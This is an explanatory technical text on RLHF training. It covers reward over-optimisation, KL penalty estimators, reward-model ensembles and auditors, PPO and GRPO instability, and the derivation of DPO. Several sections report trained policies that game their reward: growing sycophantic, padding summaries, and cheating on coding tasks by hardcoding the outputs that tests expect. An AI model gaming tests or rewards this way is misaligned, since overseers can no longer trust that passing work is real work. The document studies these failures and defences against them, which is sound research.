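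A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Any reward model that scores texts of limited length is bounded, because there are only finitely many such texts, so the theorem matters in practice only if some scores are large enough. Developers can also clip rewards to a fixed range, but this introduces errors where outcomes really do differ greatly in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

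They searched directly for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses from Llama 7B-chat. It was so improbable that, in sharp contrast to the one-in-a-million example, a policy giving it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out a much higher score.

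However, light tails are not enough to make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the highest proxy scores come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so under very strict selection the chosen responses have a quality of at most 1, even though quality has no upper limit. A KL penalty gives no general protection against errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such errors caused the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

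### Three events that people might call KL collapse

"KL collapse" has no settled meaning. It could refer to the KL divergence growing uncontrollably, outputs losing their diversity, or an inaccurate estimate of the divergence. Developers need to respond differently to each of these problems.

The KL divergence can grow uncontrollably if the penalty is too weak or a coding mistake disables it. The policy then keeps moving away from the reference policy until its text may have little in common with the reward model's training data. The gold reward usually rises with the KL divergence at first, so a rising divergence is not in itself a fault.

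A loss of diversity means that the policy gives nearly the same answer every time. The KL divergence alone can't be used to detect this. Suppose a reference policy has 100 common responses, each with a probability of 0.99%, and 100 rare ones, each with a probability of 0.01%. A policy that always gives the same common response has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. So does a policy that spreads its answers evenly over all 100 rare responses, even though its answers are much more varied. Developers therefore have to measure diversity directly, for example by sampling several answers to each prompt. The penalised objective doesn't guarantee diversity either, since its optimum can put almost all the probability on one response when β is small.

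True KL divergence is never negative, so a negative value on a training chart must be an error in the estimate. The error might be harmless sampling noise or a sign that the penalty isn't working.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

An exact calculation would need a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses they sample. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three common estimates, which other papers call k1, k2 and k3. If ρ is the policy's probability for a sampled response divided by the reference policy's, they are

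- k1 = log ρ
- k2 = ½ (log ρ)²
- k3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

The simplest estimator, k1, comes from the definition of KL divergence. It is negative whenever the policy gives the sampled response a lower probability than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, while the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The true divergence is 0.0201 nats.

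| Sampled response | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.182 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| B | −0.223 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Average over the policy's responses | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |

With k1, a single sample can be off by ten times the true KL, and the average of a small batch can easily be negative. k3 adds a term that averages zero, which cancels much of the noise without changing the expected value, and k3 is never negative. A single k2 sample is also close to the true KL here, but k2 is slightly biased, and the bias grows as the two policies move apart.

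k3 is less noisy than k1 only when the two policies are close. If the reference policy gives a response with probability 0.5 and the trained policy gives it with probability 0.001, k1 is −6.2 but k3 is about 493, so one such sample can dominate a batch.

Drawing more samples corrects a negative k1 average only if the samples come from the policy in the formula. If the responses in the example came from the reference policy instead, k1 would average −0.02 no matter how many were drawn. Responses from an older version of the policy, or sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens, can cause a milder form of this error.

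### Why an accurate estimate can be a bad loss

PPO as used for InstructGPT subtracts the KL estimate k1 from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a relative of PPO that replaces the value network with comparisons between several responses to the same prompt. It adds a different KL estimate, k3, to the loss instead. Putting the penalty in the loss gives different gradients from putting it in the reward.

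Putting the KL estimate in the loss produces a different update from putting it in the reward, because the KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy itself produces. A small change to the policy alters both the estimate for each response and how often that response appears. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so when the estimate is in the loss, the update accounts only for the change in the estimates. When the estimate is in the reward, the update accounts only for the change in how often responses appear.

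When k1 is in the loss, the part of the gradient that remains averages exactly zero. In the two-response example, raising A's probability by a tiny amount δ raises its log-probability by δ/0.6 and lowers B's by δ/0.4. These changes cancel when weighted by the responses' probabilities, so the penalty adds noise to the updates without pulling the policy back. k1 is correct in the reward because the part missing there is the one that averages zero.

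Tang and Munos show that k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single response, even though it is a biased estimate. With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of the reverse divergence D(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the policy's. The optimal policy is then β · π_ref / (λ − reward), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gives B only 1% of the time, the intended optimum at a β of 0.1 gives B 99.6% of the time, while this one gives it about 90%.

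The reversed divergence is worse at detecting rare exploits, even though its outcome may look safer. Its penalty for moving 1% of probability to the one-in-a-million response is about 0.01 nats instead of 0.08.

Programs usually compute the KL loss for a whole response by adding up a separate loss for each token, which ignores how an early token changes what the policy writes later. Tang and Munos find that such losses give at best part of the correct gradient. They identified these problems in several open-source projects, including the widely used TRL library.

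In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers and setting β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate | Place | Gradient | Result when training on fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
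| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Both stable versions worked, but k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. At a β of 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science tests. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

Shah and colleagues also trained on responses from policies that were several updates old, as large systems often do to save time. This biases the gradients of all four versions, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without any penalty. This benefit of the KL penalty is separate from preventing reward hacking. The reward was an automatic check of the answer, so there was no learned reward model to exploit, and smaller values of β gave better results with both stable versions.

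There is less agreement about how safe k3 is in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes with k3. Its models refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right, and its penalty applies to whole sequences, which probably explains the difference. Many small log ratios add up over a long text, and k3 then takes the exponential of the total. Putting k1 in the loss was a mistake that made the policy run away and the KL estimate fall sharply below zero. The gradients kept growing as the policy drifted.

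*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the reported value of k3 with the gradient of k2. That gradient is correct on fresh responses and becomes biased on old ones, though usually less than the alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends putting k1 in the reward until software libraries correct their k3 losses. This changes nothing for PPO-based RLHF, since InstructGPT already did it. But a run that used k1 in the loss had no working KL penalty, so its results can't be used to judge the penalty.

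### Several reward models instead of one

Even a correctly implemented KL penalty applies equally whether or not the reward model is reliable on the responses the policy is moving toward. Developers try to account for this by training an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons and assuming that none of them is reliable where they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which Coste and colleagues used this disagreement. One takes the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other lowers the average score when the models disagree. If three models score a response 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2 but the lowest score is 0, so under the first method a policy gains nothing from exploiting errors in only two of them.

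Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design, which is well suited to testing for over-optimisation. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploit a misleading feature if every member of the ensemble rewards it. Members trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such features. If the data make longer answers look better, five reward models can all learn to overrate length, and their agreement then makes the inflated scores look reliable. Longer training seems unlikely to help, since the shared errors are the ones the policy can still exploit.

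Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, provide figures for ensembles alongside a KL penalty and their own method. They measured how often models abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed (sycophancy), how long their summaries were, and how often they cheated on programming tasks, for instance by hardcoding the outputs that the tests expected. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

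| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Summary length, in tokens | Cheating on code | Code passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
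| PPO with auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced all three kinds of hacking but also reduced the gains from PPO, as early stopping would. The ensemble reduced hacking a little more, but the model still cheated on code over ten times as often as the supervised model. This ensemble only averaged the scores, and a more cautious rule for combining them might have worked better.

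### An auditor for the reward model

The auditor in the last row is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. Beigi and colleagues train it by having a second language model, the *hacker*, find responses that the frozen reward model scores highly and the auditor accepts. The auditor learns to recognise these responses, the hacker finds new ones, and the cycle repeats. They then freeze the auditor and run ordinary PPO training, multiplying each reward by the auditor's probability raised to an adjustable power. With a power of 1, a response with a reward of 5 and a probability of 0.1 earns 0.5.

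Much of the improvement comes from finding the exploits. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses without an auditor reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 43.1%, and using the auditor reduced it to 36.4%. The auditor made a larger difference for cheating on code.

One weakness is that the effect of multiplication depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and multiplying a negative reward by 0.1 raises it. Another weakness is that the auditor stops learning before the final policy starts training. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor has already faced a policy trained to evade it, so a policy trained with ordinary PPO should be easier to catch. That is plausible for a run of similar length. But the comparison gives one result per method and doesn't track quality as training continues, so it is weak evidence about a much longer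 run, in which the policy might find an exploit the hacker missed.

### Limits instead of penalties

With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses the penalty's weight but doesn't directly control how much of the unwanted behaviour results. In constrained RLHF, the developer sets a limit on that behaviour, and training adjusts the weight, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit.

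*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a version from the same group, repairs a model that has already learned to hack its reward. It first trains a network to tell the model's responses from those of the model before RLHF, which yields a reward function that could explain what RLHF changed. A second network splits this reward into many features. A feature counts as suspicious if it adds to the reward on known examples of hacking and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. PPO then maximises the rest of the reward, while a penalty limits the average contribution of the suspicious features, typically to 10% to 20% of what it was before. If their contribution exceeds the limit by 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the penalty's weight rises by 0.05 at that update.

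The reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the reward used in training, and the suspicious features identified hacked responses with a precision of over 90%. The four repairs, one of which was the constraint, kept capabilities within 3% of the original model's. These figures suggest that the diagnosis works on the kinds of hacking in the experiments, but they are not evidence that the constraint holds up under long optimisation. The constraint limits only the features that someone has flagged, so with further training a policy can satisfy it and still learn to exploit other errors in the reconstructed reward.

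### Discounting fragile judgements

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, leaves the reward model unchanged but adjusts how much each of its scores counts. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so the reward model's worst mistakes are those that put a response on the wrong side of the average. For each response, SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move it to the other side. This equals the difference between the response's reward and the average reward, divided by the distance between the response's internal features and the group's average features.

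Suppose two responses each score 0.5 above the average, but their features lie 10 and 2 units from the group's average. The final layer would have to change by 0.05 to reverse the first judgement and by 0.25 to reverse the second. If the method allows for a change of 0.04, it gives the first response a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.84. The method needs no extra reward models and no access to the comparisons.

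Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and instruction-following with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, again using a gold reward model as the judge. It had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of methods that included an ensemble. A gold reward model can detect over-optimisation, but a win rate doesn't show how long a method delays it. The method also can't detect confident mistakes. If a reward model strongly and consistently overrates long answers, a small change to its final layer won't reverse the judgement, so the mistaken reward keeps most of its weight.

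### Editing the reward model directly

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) removes known weaknesses from the reward model without retraining it. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one that imitates it, for example by citing a false authority or dropping a necessary caveat. In the legal and policy pairs, the two responses are nearly the same length. Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but some did far worse on particular flaws. When the flawed response left out caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time.

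A reward model's final layer computes a weighted sum of the model's internal features. For each chosen flaw, HARVE takes the response pairs that fool the reward model and finds the average direction in which the features shift from the good response to the flawed one. It then removes the part of the weights that rewards movement in those directions. Across the eight models, this raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points for the better of two fine-tuning methods. Accuracy on a separate, general benchmark rose by 2.4 points.

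The edit sometimes made other judgements worse. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 46% to 83% on the targeted flaws, but its accuracy on mathematics in the general benchmark fell from 36% to 29%. More importantly, both benchmarks score fixed pairs of responses, so they do not test whether the edit prevents over-optimisation. A policy in training would produce new responses and could find flaws that the edit never targeted.

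## Instability in PPO that does not come from the reward model

Errors in PPO's own estimates can ruin a training run, however accurate the reward is. In one experiment on programming problems, training with PPO cut a model's success rate by more than half, even though the reward came from running the programs rather than from a reward model.

### One PPO update

PPO treats every token as a separate action, but the reward model gives only one score, after the last token. To assign credit for that score to individual tokens, PPO uses the value network's predictions of the reward still to come. A token's *advantage* is an estimate of how much the reward from that token onward exceeded the value network's prediction.

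Suppose a response has three tokens and earns a reward of 1, and ignore the KL penalty. The value network predicted 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.4 before the third. The first token raised the prediction by 0.1, the second lowered it by 0.2, and the final reward beat the last prediction by 0.6. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up these changes from each token onwards, shrinking them by a factor λ (lambda) for every step further ahead:

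advantage of token t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …,

where δ_t is the change at token t.

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before the token. This gives the right update on average even if the value network is wrong, but it is noisy because it depends on everything the policy writes afterwards. At λ = 0, the advantage is less noisy but depends heavily on the value network, so the second token gets a negative advantage purely because a prediction fell. Values such as 0.95 are a compromise between noise and dependence on the value network.

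The policy update also uses a *probability ratio*, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. That second policy is only a few updates old, so it is not the reference policy. For each token, PPO then maximises

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ),

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε (epsilon) at its common value of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

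| Ratio | Advantage | Without clip | With clip | PPO uses | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Pushes its probability down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Pushes its probability up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first row, the policy has already made a good token 50% more likely. The objective stays at 1.2 if the ratio rises further, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. In the second row, the policy has made a bad token more likely. PPO takes the smaller of the two numbers, the unclipped one, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

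PPO's clip doesn't limit the gradient for a token with a negative advantage and a probability ratio above 1. This gradient grows in proportion to the ratio, so at a ratio of 10 it is ten times as strong as at a ratio of 1, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. The clip also doesn't prevent large ratios. All ratios should equal 1 at the first step on a new batch, so the clip has no effect on that step, however large the step is. After that, updates for other tokens can still change the probability of a token whose own gradient is zero.

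Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tried several clipping ranges and found that they made little difference. None stabilised training as well as a KL penalty did.

### Six sources of error

If the value network consistently predicts too little reward at some point in a response, the error affects every response in the batch, so a larger batch does not average it out.

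Advantage estimates are noisy because the same token can precede a good ending in one response and a bad one in another. This noise averages out over many samples, but each update uses only a few.

**Small batches.** If a policy solves 1% of its programming problems, a batch of 64 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no successes, while a batch of 512 has a 0.6% chance. The policy can learn what to avoid from a batch without successes, but it has no correct solution to imitate.

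**Reward scale.** Multiplying all rewards by ten makes advantages about ten times as large and the value network's squared errors about a hundred times as large. It also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. If rewards become more spread out during a run, this balance shifts even when the KL coefficient is fixed.

Generating text is slow, so developers usually take several update steps on each batch. InstructGPT's training used eight updates per batch, so by the last one, the policy had already changed seven times since it generated the responses.

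**Software mismatch.** Developers often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they round numbers differently. If the first program gives a rare token a probability of 0.001 and the second gives it 0.002, PPO's probability ratio is 2 before training has changed the model. Clipping then removes the token's gradient if its advantage is positive, but if the advantage is negative, the gradient is twice as large as it should be. Some training programs recompute the old probabilities themselves, which brings the ratio back to 1, but the responses still come from a slightly different distribution than the one being trained.

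The training logs give some indication of which problem a run has:

| Source | Likely signs in the logs |
|---|---|
| Value-function error | The value loss stays high, advantages depend on a token's position, or responses suddenly become shorter |
| Noisy advantages | Gradients vary widely between updates, even though the value loss is low |
| Small batches | Reward and gradients jump about, and settle down when the batch grows |
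| Reward scale | Gradients and value loss change when the spread of rewards changes, and the KL divergence grows unexpectedly fast or slowly |
| Reused samples | Ratios move away from 1, and more tokens hit the clip, with each step on the same batch |
| Software mismatch | Ratios differ from 1 before the first step, or the two programs report different probabilities |

These signs overlap, so developers usually have to change one setting at a time to find the cause. Training on old responses may be less harmful than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme case, which they describe as equivalent to an unlimited store of old responses, and saw only some fluctuation late in training.

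### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues first trained a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters using a plain version of PPO. The training loss stabilized and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better answers. The policy had fallen into a few fixed ways of answering that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call *pattern collapse*.

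Other measurements revealed the problem, although the reward and the loss both looked normal. Answers became longer, and the KL divergence from the supervised model changed sharply. *Perplexity* fell, which means the model became more confident about each next token. A few responses also earned far higher rewards than the rest. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring length, KL divergence and perplexity.

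Zheng and colleagues attribute pattern collapse, a form of reward hacking, to over-optimisation, but it is also relevant to instability because PPO's settings affected how soon it happened. One change was to subtract the average reward, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result at ±0.3. About three-quarters of normally distributed rewards lie beyond that limit, so most responses get either 0.3 or −0.3, and a very high score counts no more than a fairly high one. This kept training stable for a while, but the measurements were still drifting the same way, which suggested that the policy would collapse later.

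Zheng and colleagues found that only a penalty on the KL divergence or a bonus for varied output kept runs stable for long. The bonus was fragile, and changing one of its thresholds by 10% made training fail. The KL penalty's success partly fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. However, in Zheng and colleagues' work, answers also improved markedly while the KL divergence stayed close to zero.

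They combined the settings that worked best into a version called PPO-max:

- It normalises and clips rewards, using the mean and variance of past rewards.
- It subtracts a KL penalty from the reward.
- It starts the value network as a copy of the reward model, and trains it before the policy starts to change.
- It limits the size of each gradient and clips the value loss.
- It keeps only a small store of past responses.
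- It mixes in some pretraining data to preserve general language ability.

PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. People preferred its English model to the supervised model on 62% of prompts about harmful topics and preferred the supervised model on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons don't show how much PPO-max improves on plain PPO, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge they aimed for stability more than for the best final model.

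### PPO without a reward model to blame

Pattern collapse involves both the optimiser and the reward model, so it doesn't isolate the damage done by the optimiser. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which also compared PPO with DPO. They trained CodeLlama-34B, an open model for writing code, on APPS, a collection of programming competition problems. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise.

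The experiment started with a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another. The first was *advantage normalisation*, which subtracts the average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. The second was a larger batch, and the third was a reference policy that slowly follows the trained policy as a moving average of its weights. The table gives pass@5, the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved.

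| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving-average reference as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO made the model much worse at every level of difficulty. There was no learned reward model to exploit, and training rewarded almost exactly what the final test measured, so the policy could gain little reward by writing worse programs. Overtraining is also an unlikely explanation, because Xu and colleagues' procedure was to keep the version that did best on separate validation problems. This drop in performance is therefore strong evidence that PPO can fail even when the reward is not the cause.

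Xu and colleagues say that larger batches help most, but on introductory problems the larger batch added about 4 percentage points, compared with 20 for advantage normalisation. The order in which the changes were added may affect these gains, because the table has no result for a larger batch without normalisation. They also set λ to 1, which makes the advantage estimates noisiest and so leaves more noise for both changes to reduce.

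Advantage normalisation subtracts the average advantage, which removes any value network error that is the same for every response, and then divides by the standard deviation. If passing programs earn a reward of 10, failing ones earn 0, and 10% pass, the expected reward is 1. When the value network predicts this correctly, a success has an advantage of 9 and a failure has one of −1. The standard deviation is 3, so normalisation turns these into 3 and −0.33. If the value network wrongly predicts 5, the advantages are 5 and −5, and the update strongly lowers the probability of the 90% of programs that fail. Normalisation brings the advantages back to 3 and −0.33.

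With a moving-average reference, the KL penalty measures the policy's distance from its recent past instead of from its starting point. This gives the policy room to learn difficult tasks but also lets it drift a long way over time. Such drift is fairly safe when the reward comes from tests, but allowing it with a learned reward model weakens the protection the penalty is meant to give.

The ordinary KL penalty also helped in a separate experiment on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, where average pass@5 was 13.0% without the penalty and 15.1% with β at 0.1. The penalty may have steadied the updates, as it did in Shah and colleagues' runs on old responses.

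Basic PPO worked well on a dialogue dataset, where training against a learned reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.532 to 0.706, as measured by a separate reward model. All three changes together added only another 0.012. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, basic PPO raised the share of problems solved within 10 attempts from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered the share solved within 1,000 attempts from 12.0% to 7.7%. This suggests the policy got better at the kinds of solution it already produced most often and stopped producing others.

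### Value networks fail on long chains of reasoning

Plain PPO can collapse on hard mathematics problems, where models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its scores fell. The automatic check scored only the final answer, so it did not favour short responses.

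Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to the value network, which began as a copy of a reward model. Reward models are trained to score complete responses and tend to give unfinished ones low scores. The copied network's predictions therefore rose as a response went on, whether or not the reasoning was good. GAE credits each rise to the tokens before it. Early tokens have more of these rises ahead of them, so their advantages were the most inflated. They argue that this bias towards early tokens pushed the policy to write shorter responses.

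A reward model was therefore involved in this failure, though not as the source of the reward. Yuan and colleagues fixed the problem by training the value network before changing the policy. They sampled responses from the fixed policy and trained the value network on the rewards those responses earned. After this, responses no longer collapsed in length. Zheng and colleagues had also found that training the value network first made PPO steadier, but the value network's starting point made no lasting difference in their chat experiments. This may be because chat responses are usually much shorter.

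Long responses cause another problem. With λ at 0.95, the final reward's weight shrinks by 5% per token, so 100 tokens before the end it is about 0.6% (0.95^100). The value network's training target there comes almost entirely from its own earlier predictions, so its errors can persist. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the value network, so that it learns directly from final rewards, and kept a lower λ for the policy, which is more sensitive to noise. With the value network's λ fixed at 1, the model solved 41.9% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, when the policy's λ was 0.99, and 29.4% when it was 1. Plain PPO solved 5.6% with the same maximum response length.

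*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group at ByteDance, made λ depend on response length. The policy's λ was 1 − 1/(0.05 × length), which is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The paper combined this with six other changes and then removed each one in turn. The scores are average percentages of AIME 2024 problems solved.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
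| VAPO without training the value network first | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for value network and policy | 33 |
| VAPO with a λ that ignores length | 45 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, and none crashed. Fixing the value network made the largest difference, which supports Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis. This result is weaker evidence about PPO with chat responses of a few hundred tokens, because the final reward fades less over shorter responses.

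### Leaving out the value network

A developer can also avoid value-function error by dropping the value network and comparing several responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does.

REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than PPO that makes responses more likely in proportion to their advantage. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) computes each response's advantage as its reward minus a baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Excluding the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the update is correct on average. RLOO treats a whole response as one action, so every token gets the same advantage. In its basic form, RLOO uses each response for only one update and needs no probability ratio or clip.

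GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip but changes the advantage. As Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, it subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0:

| Method | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
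|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Here the two sets of advantages differ by a single factor for each prompt, and that factor varies between prompts because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This can cause trouble with a learned reward model. If the model scores two responses 1.00 and 1.01, RLOO gives them advantages of −0.01 and 0.01, while GRPO gives them −1 and 1. Under GRPO, a difference that may be pure noise then has as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

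Leaving out the value network, which is often as large as the policy, saves a lot of memory but requires more sampling. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that the noise in the group average shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, and suggest groups of at least 64. Groups in which all rewards are equal provide no information about which response was better. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no success, so the policy learns nothing from most of the samples.

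In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GRPO solved 35.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 5.6% for plain PPO and 41.9% for PPO with a repaired value network. *VAPO* likewise reports 60 points, against 50 for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. The value network doesn't account for that whole gap, because VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and it scored 54 without that step. Having no value network is thus much better than having a badly trained one, but it is less clear how much a good one adds.

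RLOO and GRPO are still affected by noisy advantages, small batches and software mismatch, and GRPO also reuses samples. GRPO-type runs can collapse even when the reward is an automatic check. Both methods also need a reward for every sampled response. In RLHF that reward still comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the policy can exploit the model's mistakes, as it can under PPO.

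## The argument for training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model as well as the value network. It is the best-known *offline preference loss*, a loss that trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling new responses.

### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the optimal policy, π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse, starting with a policy and working out which reward would make it optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

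r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. It takes little compute because it needs only the probabilities that the two policies give to one response. The second term contains the infeasible sum over all responses, but it depends only on the prompt.

In the earlier two-response example, with β at 0.1, the optimal policy raised B's probability from 1% to 99.6%. Its implicit rewards are −0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, and β · log Z is 0.54. Adding 0.54 to each implicit reward recovers the original rewards, 0 and 1. The difference between the two responses' rewards is 1 either way.

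The Bradley-Terry model uses only this gap. When the new expression for the reward replaces r in the reward model's loss, β · log Z(x) appears once for the preferred response and once for the rejected one, and cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

This is still the loss for fitting a reward model, but the scores now come from the policy. Training adjusts the policy until its implicit rewards predict people's choices, and the policy is by construction optimal for those rewards.

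Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function equals an implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

### What one update does

For each pair, the gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. This push is weighted by β times the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the rejected response being the better one. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so that probability is 0.5 for every pair. After that, the pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order get the most weight, as they do when training a reward model.

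Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without this weighting, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarisation, it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to lowering probabilities without any constraint. A log-probability has no lower bound, so an unweighted loss keeps pushing down the probability of rejected responses, however unlikely they already are.

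A DPO training step reads a batch of pairs from a file, computes each response's probability under the policy and the reference policy, and takes a gradient step. It uses two networks instead of PPO's four, and the loss function is only a few lines of code.

### The evidence in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimises the RLHF objective by training GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and used the classifier to label all six pairs. Across 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It beat PPO trained on the classifier's scores, so errors in a learned reward can't explain the whole gap between DPO and PPO. The task favoured DPO, though, because the labels had no noise and the pairs came from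 the model that DPO started from.

The other tests used human comparisons. When the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was trained to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

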